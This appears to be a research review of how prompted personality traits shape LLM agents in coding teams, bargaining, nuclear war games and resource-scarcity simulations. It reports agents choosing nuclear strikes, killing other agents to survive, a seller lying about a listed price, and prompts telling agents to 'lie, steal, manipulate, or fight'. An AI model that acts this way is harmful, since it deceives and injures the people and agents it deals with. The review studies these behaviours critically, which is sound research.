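With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o recovered most of its research milestones, so its collapse seems to have depended largely on the hostile adjectives. Grok-3 and DeepSeek recovered very little. In coding, GPT-4o and Grok-3 stopped expressing disagreement in their messages, while DeepSeek did so about as rarely as it had with the hostile adjectives. *φ* ranged from 0.44 for Grok-3 to 0.89 for DeepSeek, whereas the hostile adjectives had made the models behave alike, with all three between 0.93 and 0.95.

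Grok-3's results don't fit well with the idea that poor communication causes the losses. With the neutral prompt, its *φ* in coding was the same as with no personality, but its research milestones still fell by 27%. Its research teams may have communicated differently from its coding teams, or the prompt may have harmed the work in a way that *φ* doesn't capture.

The control also changes more than the tone. The original prompt called the agent selfish, uncooperative and distrustful. The neutral one drops all of that and describes a candid colleague who dislikes diplomacy, who could still be generous. GPT-4o's recovery could therefore come from the milder personality as well as the politer wording. A cleaner test would describe selfishness in neutral language, for example by saying the agent puts its own goals first.

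### One critic in the team

A disagreeable agent might be useful if it stops its teammates from settling too early on a bad idea. To test this, Keluskar and colleagues gave the hostile adjectives to one agent in an otherwise ordinary team and placed it in the first, second or third position.

| | No critic | First | Second | Third | All disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, coding** | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
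| **GPT-4o, research** | 10.5 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| **Grok-3, coding** | 14.2 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| **Grok-3, research** | 17.0 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| **DeepSeek V3.1, coding** | 12.1 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| **DeepSeek V3.1, research** | 9.8 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

They conclude that a critic in the lead position can match or slightly exceed the baseline, but in their table, none of the 18 teams with a critic did better than the team without one. The lead position was the least harmful for GPT-4o and Grok-3 but not for DeepSeek. In several cases, one disagreeable agent did more damage than a whole team of disagreeable agents. This was only a pilot, and a critic described as skeptical and careful might do better than one described as selfish and cold.

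In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose its own partner from six candidates, rather than assigning one as in the experiments above. Each candidate's description gave one strength and one drawback in neutral words, and the researchers told the agent that all six were equally capable. Claude Haiku 4.5, with no assigned personality, picked the conscientious candidate in 103 of 150 trials, the open one in 33 and the neurotic one in 14. The neurotic picks were mostly for analytical work, where vigilance counted in that candidate's favor. In another 225 trials the choosing agent also had a personality, and across all 375 trials it never picked the agreeable candidate.

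Wang and colleagues call this a striking miscalibration, because a 2006 meta-analysis of human teams found a correlation of .24 between average agreeableness and performance. That seems too strong, since a 2024 update found much weaker effects, the largest being .10 for conscientiousness. Still, if agents pick their own partners, agreeable ones may rarely be chosen, which would limit how much their agreeableness can help a team.

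### Agreement in bargaining

Personality had its clearest effects in bargaining, where both sides again had the same personality. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, with about 100 negotiations per condition.

| | Baseline | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
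| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |

Another table in the paper lists Claude's baseline as 40%, which would make its rise smaller but still large. Grok-3 never reached a deal under any prompt, so we can't learn anything about the effect of personality from its agreement rate.

Keluskar and colleagues tested whether agents told to be very uncooperative were just treating this as an order to refuse. For comparison, they ran a control in which agents had to keep making proposals but never accept one. GPT-4o's disagreeable agents almost never accepted a proposal, but they did bargain, moving away from their opening offer in 90% of negotiations, compared with 95% at baseline and 63% in the control. Claude's disagreeable agents moved in 36% of negotiations, while its control agents ended the talks at the first turn.

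DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, with disagreeable agents moving in 47% of negotiations and control agents in 87%. The effect of low agreeableness therefore depends on the model, and it is not the same as that of an instruction to refuse. The paper's claim that disagreeable agents make counteroffers at nearly the normal rate fits only GPT-4o.

### What an agreeable negotiator gives up

The agreement rate does not measure the price that the agents agree on. Huang and Hadfi (2024) had already studied price in *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*, using an early version of GPT-4. They ran 1,499 negotiations between a buyer and a seller over 60 items from online classified ads. Each agent received a random mix of all five traits, described with 15 adjectives.

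More agreeable sellers tended to concede more (a correlation of .26) and gain less (−.26). For buyers, the correlations were .05 and −.06. In one negotiation, a highly disagreeable seller told the buyer that a speaker listed at $50 was priced at $80, then sold it for $60.

Huang and Hadfi also found that agreeable sellers reached slightly better joint outcomes, with a correlation of .12. This doesn't mean that the two sides had more to share. If the seller won't go below $30 and the buyer won't go above $50, the measure of joint utility at a price *p* is

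(*p* − 30)(50 − *p*) / 20²

The score is higher when the split is more even. A price of $40 scores 0.25 and a price of $46 scores 0.16, although the two gains add up to $20 in both cases.

Agreeableness correlated at only about .05 to .07 with reaching a deal at all, far less than the jump between 1% and 71% in GPT-4o's later results would suggest. Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap. Huang and Hadfi combined agreeableness with four other traits and included mild levels such as "a bit" agreeable, while Keluskar and colleagues compared extremes and gave both sides the same level.

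In a much larger experiment, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues had 253 people write prompts for GPT-4o-mini negotiators, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between these agents. GPT-4.5 rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth. Warmer agents reached more deals. In negotiations over several issues at once, such as the terms of a lease, they also earned more points overall. When a deal was reached, though, they earned fewer points from it than colder agents did. The participants wrote their own prompts, so the warm ones may have differed in other ways too.

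Whether high agreeableness earns agents more therefore depends on how many deals would otherwise fail. In Keluskar's experiment, GPT-4o agents closed nearly twice as many deals with high agreeableness as at baseline. If a failed negotiation earns nothing, they could make about half as much per deal and still come out even. Where almost every negotiation succeeds anyway, agents given the same prompt would mostly give money away. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) found that in a refund dispute, highly agreeable agents eventually gave up more than 40% of what they had first asked for, while disagreeable agents gave up less than 10% for most of the conversation.

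In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), more agreeable GPT-4 agents scored lower in disputes, both as buyers and as sellers, but none of the Big Five traits predicted how well people did. As in the one-move games, the models act out a trait more consistently than people with that trait do.

### Is agreeableness already saturated?

Keluskar and colleagues noticed that low agreeableness had large effects while high agreeableness seemed to have hardly any. They argue that RLHF and constitutional AI have already made the models cooperative, so a prompt can't add much more agreeableness, but a prompt for low agreeableness changes a lot because it works against the training. They conclude that personality prompts are mainly a way to make agents adversarial.

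Their own bargaining results contradict this. High agreeableness raised GPT-4o's agreement rate by 34 percentage points, and low agreeableness lowered it by 36. Claude's rate rose by 29 points and fell by 31. The 95% intervals for high agreeableness and the baseline don't overlap in either model, although only GPT-4o's rise is reported as significant. DeepSeek's rise from 18% to 26% could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also found more deals with warmer prompts, which is hard to explain if a model has no agreeableness left to gain.

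The part about RLHF is untested, because all four models had already been through post-training. To test it, researchers would have to give the same prompts to base models and see whether high agreeableness has more effect there. The indirect evidence is mixed. Han and colleagues found that fine-tuned models rated themselves about half a standard deviation higher in agreeableness, which fits the explanation. But an agreeable persona still raised those ratings strongly, so they weren't already at the maximum.

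*MTI* (2026) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 on behaviour rather than self-ratings. Compliance rose from 0 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, while sociality changed by only 0.02. One pair of models is limited evidence, but it suggests that training a model to follow instructions is different from making it sociable. In small open models, post-training usually lowered cooperation in repeated games, the opposite of what saturation by RLHF would predict.

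The remaining, simpler explanation is that a prompt can only change behaviour that has room to change. In coding, GPT-4o and Grok-3 almost never disagreed with a teammate even without the prompt, so a prompt for more agreeableness had little disagreement to remove. In bargaining, the models that made any deals started with deal rates between 18 and 37%, which could rise or fall. The explanation also fits Sakai's cooperative GPT models, whose cooperation was easier to lower than to raise, and Ong's uncooperative Mistral-Nemo, whose cooperation was easy to raise. It doesn't depend on which stage of training set the starting point.

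Room to improve doesn't guarantee improvement. High agreeableness raised Claude's coding milestones from 12.1 to 17.5 but lowered DeepSeek's from 10.7 to 8.2, and neither change was significant. Prompting agents to be agreeable is worth trying where they fail to agree, but it is probably pointless where they already agree too readily.

### Training an agent to slow a group down

A group that agrees too readily needs someone to question its reasoning, preferably without insulting anyone. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) trained agents for this role and compared how different training methods affected the groups the agents joined.

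One task is a logic puzzle. A group sees four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and has to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct answer is to turn over A and 7. Turning over 4 is useless, because the rule allows an even number to have a consonant behind it. In the other task, the group works out the weights of five blocks with a balance scale.

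GPT-4o generated the training data. At each point in a discussion, it wrote several possible interventions, played the group members, and rated how much each intervention helped. The best and worst interventions formed a pair. Nath and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with six methods, including SFT, DPO and PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm often used in RLHF. They also used FAAF, which Nath had helped develop for this kind of agent.

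Like DPO, FAAF trains the model to favour the better intervention over the worse one. It measures that preference once with a description of the group's disagreement in the prompt and once without, then pushes the sum of the two measurements toward a fixed target. This is meant to teach the model which disagreements matter as well as how to respond to them.

Each trained agent joined groups of GPT-4o-mini agents in 50 conversations of ten turns per task. In a second condition, the group members had to acknowledge the trained agent's suggestions without acting on them. The table shows four of the six methods.

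| | Card puzzle solved | Solved when the group disregards the agent | Facts agreed in the block task | Share of agreed facts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SFT** | 35.5% | 28.3% | 4.3 | 12.4% |
| **PPO** | 40.9% | 38.2% | 3.8 | 7.0% |
| **DPO** | 41.8% | 42.8% | 5.7 | 16.6% |
| **FAAF** | 48.5% | 52.6% | 5.1 | 7.1% |

In the block task, groups with the DPO agent agreed on the most facts, but the share of those facts that were wrong was also the highest. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of a good discussion, which is also a reason not to read a low *φ* as a sign of good teamwork. However, when groups disregarded the agent's suggestions, the error rate fell to 8.4% for DPO and rose to 13.4% for PPO.

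Nath and colleagues expected standard methods to do worse in that condition because DPO and PPO assume that the action an agent chooses is the one that takes effect, but group members can reinterpret or ignore what the agent says. The results only partly supported this. With four of the six methods, including DPO, groups solved the card puzzle more often when they disregarded the agent. Nath and colleagues suggest that resisting the agent's suggestions made group members restate their beliefs until they converged. Another possibility is that an 8-billion-parameter model often gives GPT-4o-mini bad advice.

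A group with no intervening agent would help decide between these explanations, but the comparison includes only the six trained agents. All six also started from a model that had already been preference-tuned. The experiment therefore compares ways of training for one specialised job, and can't show how general RLHF affects a model's behaviour as a teammate.

In a follow-up, *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) trained the group members instead. Their method compares the probabilities of a member's possible replies with and without a statement in the prompt that the partner's suggestion won't help. Larger differences bring larger penalties, so training favours changing the answer only when the improvement in the result outweighs the penalty. If the cards are U, S, 8 and 9 and a partner proposes turning over 8, the member should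 still choose U and 9. They report that groups trained this way reached shared conclusions more successfully on average.

They argue that standard preference tuning makes agents ignore useful suggestions, yet their main example is an agent that accepts a bad one. Their proof shows only that standard training is generally not optimal when partners' suggestions vary in quality, not whether the resulting agents listen too little or too much.

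## Attack, coercion and escalation

Researchers have used simulated wars and simulated competition for food to study agents that can injure the other side or put it out of action. A disagreeable agent can insult its teammates on a coding team or refuse every offer in a negotiation, but it cannot do this kind of harm in either setting.

### Eight nations and an escalation score

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, January 2024) describes an early test in which eight copies of one model each led a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Every day, each agent wrote down its private reasoning and chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements through cyberattacks to nuclear strikes. It could also send messages. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences for everyone. The prompts didn't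 mention that the world was simulated, and some nations had conflicting goals. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began neutrally, after an invasion or after a cyberattack.

To compare runs, they gave every action a score. A de-escalating action counts −2, a status-quo action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A nation that takes one posturing action, one non-violent escalation and one de-escalating action in a day therefore scores 14. The escalation score is the average over the eight nations. From the neutral start, the results were:

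| | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| **Claude 2.0** | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| **Llama-2-70B Chat** | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| **GPT-4-Base** | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.1 |

GPT-4-Base, the only model here without post-training, chose nuclear action about 7% of the time from each of the three starting points. No tuned model exceeded 0.21%, and GPT-4, the model in the table most closely related to GPT-4-Base, never used nuclear weapons.

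The average score does not reflect this difference, since GPT-3.5 scores slightly higher than the base model. Based on a calculation from the published counts, nuclear actions account for about 11 of the base model's 19 points but less than 1 of GPT-3.5's 21. GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions in total, most of them much milder. The nuclear rate is therefore more useful than the average score for measuring catastrophic acts.

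The gap between GPT-4-Base and GPT-4 suggests that post-training restrains violence, but it doesn't show that RLHF is responsible. The base model also lacked instruction tuning, so it may have been bad at the task. An agent picking at random from 27 actions would choose each one 3.7% of the time, and a rate of 7% isn't far above that. One of the base model's justifications for a nuclear attack ended with "We have it! Let's use it.", which reads more like a careless continuation of a text than a strategy. The base model also received a shorter prompt that left out the record of past actions, although Rivera and colleagues report that changes to the prompt made no significant difference.

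The tuned models also differed a lot from one another. OpenAI trained both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with RLHF, but GPT-3.5 escalated about twice as much. In one run, GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack on a rival because the rival had acquired nuclear weapons.

Still, the result contrasts with CoopShift, where small base models often contributed more to a common pot than their post-trained versions did. Post-training could make an agent both less generous and less violent, but the two results come from different models in different settings, and nobody has shown both effects in a single model.

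### Nuclear crises between newer models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reported 21 simulated crises in which current models were mostly not reluctant to use nuclear weapons, as they should be if post-training restrains violence. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself.

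On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action at the same time. The action didn't have to match the signal. Actions came from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through conventional war to all-out nuclear war. The models received only verbal descriptions of these options.

The table shows how often each model reached a given level or higher. Each percentage is out of 14 appearances because each model played both sides of the game against itself. One appearance is therefore worth about 7 percentage points.

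| | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. The game sometimes randomly replaced an action with a more extreme one, and these accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini's all-out war was the only deliberate one.

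Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action they took was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices.

Coercion mostly failed. After an action at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Claude's actions matched what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels, but at middle levels 70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced.

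### Does RLHF set a threshold?

GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when a scenario had a deadline. In scenarios without one, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its appearances and lost all four games against other models. When there was a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight games. Payne suggests that RLHF rewards a model for sounding peaceful and so makes it unlikely to escalate unless it faces certain defeat. Even GPT-5.2's most extreme plans limited strikes to military targets, which Payne takes as a sign that some restraint survives.

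A simpler explanation for at least part of this may be that GPT-5.2 pays close attention to when the game ends. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 often defected in the last round, when the opponent could no longer respond, and the same is true of a strike on the final turn. This wouldn't explain why GPT-5.2 was so passive in the open-ended games, where it held back even as it kept losing ground.

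RLHF alone also can't explain the results, because Claude and Gemini are tuned models too, and both used nuclear weapons more often than GPT-5.2 did. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the link. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so differences between the scenarios could account for part of the apparent effect of time pressure.

### What a war game can show

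Payne's game rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. A side that made a concession would therefore usually have lost territory, however the opponent interpreted it. Payne finds the absence of concessions remarkable and somewhat alarming. The rules make it less surprising, although the models could still have tried a small concession at some point in 329 turns.

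The prompts also assigned each leader a personality. One was cautious and intellectual, and the other was unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, it partly repeated its prompt. Some scenarios included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press on.

Payne answers the charge of priming by pointing out that every model played both leaders and kept its own style, and that models with identical briefs behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the briefs don't explain the differences between models, but they may still have made all three models escalate more. Only a version with neutral leaders could test that. There were also no human players, so we can't say how far people would have escalated under the same rules.

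*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a newer benchmark by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), avoids some of these problems. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 76 expert-written crises. Each crisis was a single question with five possible answers: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. There was no territory to win. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers, and almost all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but it also chose no escalation most often, at 58%.

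These per-turn rates aren't directly comparable with Payne's, which count whether something happened at any point in a game. An agent that made a nuclear threat on 10% of its turns, independently each time, would make at least one in 88% of 20-turn games, so the length of the games could explain much of the threatening. Length can't easily explain the nuclear use, because a rate of 1.9% per turn would produce at least one use in only about 32% of such games. The scoring, the assigned leaders and an opponent that was also escalating could all plausibly explain the rest.

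Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. With that much variation between identical runs, 21 games are enough to show that current models will use nuclear weapons in a game, but not to rank the three models reliably.

### Two agents and no food

Language models have presumably been trained on the large literature about deterrence and first strikes that war games draw on. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used a much simpler setting. Agents moved around a grid where every step used up energy, and an agent that ran out died. They could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt described these rules but gave no goal.

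In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. Without outside help, an attack could only delay the attacker's death. Masumori and Ikegami then repeated the test with one extra sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked with the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 83% | 0% | 17% |
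| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 0% | 83% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never attacked either. Some attackers announced what they were doing, and one of them apologised first.

All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the extra sentence and in one with it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The contrast between GPT-4o and the five models that never attacked is better supported.

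Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct that models absorbed from human writing. They argue that GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" version supports this, because the model attacked when it took the threat seriously. But another of their experiments fits badly with a general drive to survive, and suggests that the models that attacked didn't simply have a stronger one. They told agents to fetch a treasure behind a lethal patch of poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed to stay alive in half its trials, walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which never attacked and usually gave its energy away, obeyed in only a third of trials.

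They also write that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. The table mostly shows that models from the same period, and even from the same company, can respond to identical scarcity in opposite ways.

The prompt also contributed to the attacks. It gave no goal, but it included the rules that agents die at zero energy and that killing another agent yields energy, which comes close to suggesting the attack. The researchers saw similar behaviour with milder wordings, such as "attack" without "kill".

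### Selfish agents that attack each other

Agents with an assigned character can find targets that the prompt never mentioned. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a band of prehistoric hunter-gatherers. The version published in 2026 used GPT-5-mini for each agent. Every run started with eight agents, two of each moral type. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about others who did the same, kin-focused agents only about relatives, and selfish agents only about themselves. Agents could gather plants, hunt, share health points, reproduce, rob or fight.

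A successful robbery moves health points from the victim to the robber, whereas in a fight the victim is damaged and the attacker loses a point. The only use of fighting is therefore to weaken or remove someone, which makes it a clearer measure of aggression than anything in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

When food was scarce, one selfish agent sometimes attacked the other. In one run, a selfish agent reasoned that the other would compete with it to reproduce and was therefore its most dangerous opponent. It attacked on the second step without provocation and kept attacking. The victim never fought back and spent its turns trying to join a hunt. The more cooperative agents then killed the weakened victim, and a few steps later they killed the attacker, which no longer had a possible ally.

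Zhou and colleagues call the selfish agents' attacks on their own type emergent because the prompt doesn't ask for them. The label fits the choice of target, but it fits the violence less well, because the prompt tells each selfish agent that nothing matters except its own lifespan and reproduction, and that it is willing to "lie, steal, manipulate, or fight if necessary". Each agent could also see the moral type of every other agent.

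Being left out of hunts probably did selfish agents more harm than attacking each other, though the researchers suggest that this self-purging helps to explain why selfish agents do so badly. The killings were rare, by the researchers' own account, and the survival counts give their explanation little support. At least one selfish agent survived to the end in a quarter of the runs, both when food was plentiful (two of eight) and when it was scarce (one of four). When agents couldn't see each other's types, no selfish agents survived in any of the four runs, mainly because others noticed how they behaved and stopped hunting with them.

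### Cooperative agents that refuse to attack

In some games, attacking is the only way to stop another player from ruining a shared resource. In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) used one such game, Commons Harvest from DeepMind's Melting Pot. Three agents pick apples from six trees. Apples grow back faster when other apples are close by, and a tree dies when someone takes its last apple. An agent can zap another player to remove it for five steps. GPT-4 chose the actions, while GPT-3.5 did most of the planning and reflection.

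The researchers told all three agents to be cooperative, told all three to be selfish, or gave them no personality, and ran each condition ten times. Cooperative agents attacked least and collected the fewest apples. Agents without a personality collected the most, and selfish agents came in between. Agents that were only told to be selfish attacked about as often as agents with no personality. When the prompt also explained what selfishness meant in this game, selfish agents attacked less and explored more, which the researchers couldn't explain.

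Mosquera and colleagues conclude that the models equate cooperation with not attacking, even where attacking may be the only workable response to an uncooperative player. The low attack counts support the first part of this conclusion, but the second part is more of an inference. Every cooperative agent in this comparison played with other cooperative agents, so it isn't obvious whom it should have attacked. Attacks thin out the competition around a tree, so the lower harvest may come from their absence, but no experiment changed the attacks while holding the rest of the behaviour fixed.

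A better test would have put cooperative agents against hostile ones. The researchers had two agents play against two bots that had learned to strip trees and attack others, but they didn't compare personalities in that setup. The bots attacked almost five times as often as the agents and collected more apples. If a cooperative prompt does stop an agent from defending itself, it would hurt the agent most against opponents like these, as it hurt the exploitable agents in Sakai's and Ong's games.

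A low agreeableness score made GPT-4o defect in every round of Sakai's game, but the selfish prompt changed little here, perhaps partly because "selfish" doesn't point to any one action. A selfish player could attack, explore or just pick apples. Steering against altruism was similarly weak in Sun and Zhang's experiments, although the cause there was probably the vector.

Information about another player had a stronger effect. In another experiment, the agents learned at the start that one of them, Pedro, was entirely selfish and a danger to the trees. The two agents without a personality then aimed 86% of their attacks at Pedro, compared with the 50% expected if each chose between its two possible targets at random. A description of another player can therefore direct an agent's aggression even when the agent has no aggressive personality. In this game, that helped to protect the trees,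 but an agent that could spread false descriptions of a rival might use the same effect for coercion.

### Scarcity, survival, opportunity and character

Most of these simulations make food or territory scarce, and most describe a threat to the survival of the agent or its nation. All of them list attack among the available actions, and many assign the agent a character or a set of goals. Because these conditions usually occur together, it is hard to tell which ones matter.

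Researchers have varied character on its own more cleanly than anything else. Besides the personalities in the apple game, there is an experiment by Fu (2026), in *"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"*, in which DeepSeek-V3 played four eight-year-old boys in the same eight school situations, such as being pushed or dividing up sweets. Psychologists distinguish reactive aggression, an angry response to provocation, from proactive aggression, which is calm and aims at some gain. Over 1,920 runs, a language model rated the boys' behaviour from 0 to 10:

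| Assigned character | Retaliation | Dominance | Selfishness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reactive** | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| **Proactive** | 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| **Both** | 7.6 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| **Non-aggressive** | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The character descriptions clearly caused the difference, because nothing else in the situations changed. But the descriptions almost guarantee the result. The reactive boy is described as lashing out before he can think, and the proactive boy as gaining nothing from fighting back against an accident. The more useful finding is that the proactive character hardly retaliated but scored high on dominance. A safety test that only checks whether an agent retaliates when provoked would miss this kind of aggression.

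Jensen and colleagues kept a crisis the same and changed only the country that the model was advising, which is close to varying the model's character. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This resembles the stereotyped play of agreeable agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that here a country's name was enough without a description of temperament.

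The evidence on scarcity is weaker. Zhou and colleagues varied the food supply separately, but they report which agents survived rather than how often agents attacked. Mosquera and colleagues cut the number of trees to one, which also put all three agents in a confined space, and they compared harvests rather than attacks. Cooperative agents kept the single tree alive slightly longer, but their harvest was not clearly better. The two starving agents on Masumori and Ikegami's grid differed from the larger population in number, starting energy and position as well as in food.

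Nobody has isolated the effect of a survival goal. All of Zhou's agents had one, and none of Masumori and Ikegami's were instructed to survive. The nuclear benchmark comes closest to testing this. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to a crisis scenario, telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. The additions increased the rate of nuclear options in three of the eight models. Because the two sentences always appeared together, either the threat to survival or the mention of a nuclear strike could have caused the increase.

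That second possibility is worth testing separately. Researchers could keep the attack action and vary how prominently the prompt mentions it, or what the attacker gains. In Payne's game and on the energy grid, the rules rewarded the attacker directly. Removing that reward while leaving the attack available would show which models still attack.

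## Personality in networks and under selection

Two agreeable agents do well together. In a larger population, they also meet agents that exploit them, and a user who sees an exploiter earning more may copy its settings.

Suppose 90% of a population always cooperate, 10% always defect, and each agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a random partner. With the usual payoffs, a cooperator earns 3 points against another cooperator and 0 against a defector, so cooperators average 2.7. A defector earns 5 points against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, so defectors average 4.6. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, cooperators average 3*x* and defectors average 1 + 4*x*, so defectors earn more whatever *x* is. If low earners copy high earners, defection spreads until everyone earns 1 point instead of the 3 they would earn if everyone cooperated.

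Repeated play can reverse this. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, and two constant defectors earn 10 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, it earns 9 and the defector earns 14. If a share *x* of players use tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat averages 9 + 21*x* and defection averages 10 + 4*x*. Tit-for-tat earns more once *x* passes 1/17, or about 6%.

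A cooperative agent can therefore survive selection if it stops cooperating with defectors. Personality steering weakened this response in Ong's experiment and in the older models that Sakai and colleagues tested.

Cooperation also depends on which agents interact. If every agent has four neighbours, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 12 points a round. A defector earns 8 with one cooperating neighbour and 12 with two. Cooperators can persist in clusters as long as each defector at a cluster's edge has only one cooperating neighbour.

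### Sixteen personality types in pairs

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave each agent a fixed personality, one of the 16 Myers-Briggs types, and had the agents play first in pairs and then on networks. The types combine four either-or distinctions, such as thinking versus feeling and extraverted versus introverted. The scheme is popular but not well regarded in personality research, because people's scores vary continuously and many fall near the middle. Qiu uses it as a heuristic for writing prompts because either-or labels are easy to switch.

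Copies of Llama-3.2-3B played every pairing of types ten times, for 20 rounds each time. Each agent's prompt described its own type and named its opponent's. Qiu later repeated the test with other small models, including Gemma 3 4B.

| | Cooperation, feeling types | Cooperation, thinking types | Points, feeling types | Points, thinking types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 76.4% | 21.7% | 41.2 | 45.5 |
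| **Gemma 3 4B** | 57.8% | 2.1% | 35.5 | 31.5 |

The other three distinctions had little or no effect on cooperation in Llama. Some of the feeling descriptions include the phrase "value harmony and cooperation", which nearly names the cooperative choice. But the gap between feeling and thinking types remained when the prompt gave only the type's label, so the model evidently has its own stereotypes of the types. With no personality information, Llama cooperated 7.4% of the time, less often than even the thinking types.

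In Llama, the thinking types led by only 4 points. They would have led by about 16 if partners had cooperated equally often with both groups, so feeling types must have received more cooperation in return. One likely reason is that opponents could see their type. When Qiu removed the agents' own personalities but still told them their opponent's type, the agents cooperated more with feeling types than with thinking types.

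In Gemma, the feeling types earned more. Some of them cooperated with each other almost always, while thinking types cooperated with hardly anyone. Qiu suggests that Gemma's feeling types also retaliated, which would have stopped the thinking types from gaining much. The game matters too, since feeling types also earned more when Llama played the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator.

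### The same types on a network

Qiu then placed 50 Llama agents with random types on four networks. In the regular network, every agent had four neighbours. The two small-world networks started as rings in which each agent was linked to those nearest it, and the program then redirected about 10% of the links at random in one and about 50% in the other. In the scale-free network, a few hubs had far more neighbours than the other agents. Each agent played all its neighbours for 20 rounds, and its prompt included the share of them that had cooperated in the previous round.

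The table gives the share of links on which both agents cooperated, in three runs with different random starts. The last column gives each network's clustering (how often an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other) in the first run.

| | First run | Second run | Third run | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regular** | 47.8% | 64.6% | 52.1% | 0.09 |
| **Small-world, 10% redirected** | 45.6% | 62.7% | 51.0% | 0.34 |
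| **Small-world, 50% redirected** | 36.7% | 58.1% | 47.8% | 0.14 |
| **Scale-free** | 42.0% | 54.5% | 45.5% | 0.26 |

Qiu concludes that tight local clusters protect cooperation in the regular network, while long-range shortcuts let exploiters reach distant cooperators. The last column contradicts this, because the regular network is the least clustered of the four. It also has shorter paths between agents than the first small-world network. It seems to be a random network in which every agent has four neighbours, rather than a lattice.

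Giving every agent the same number of neighbours may help, since redirecting links makes those numbers unequal and hubs make them more so. This is a guess from three runs, which differ from one another more than the networks do.

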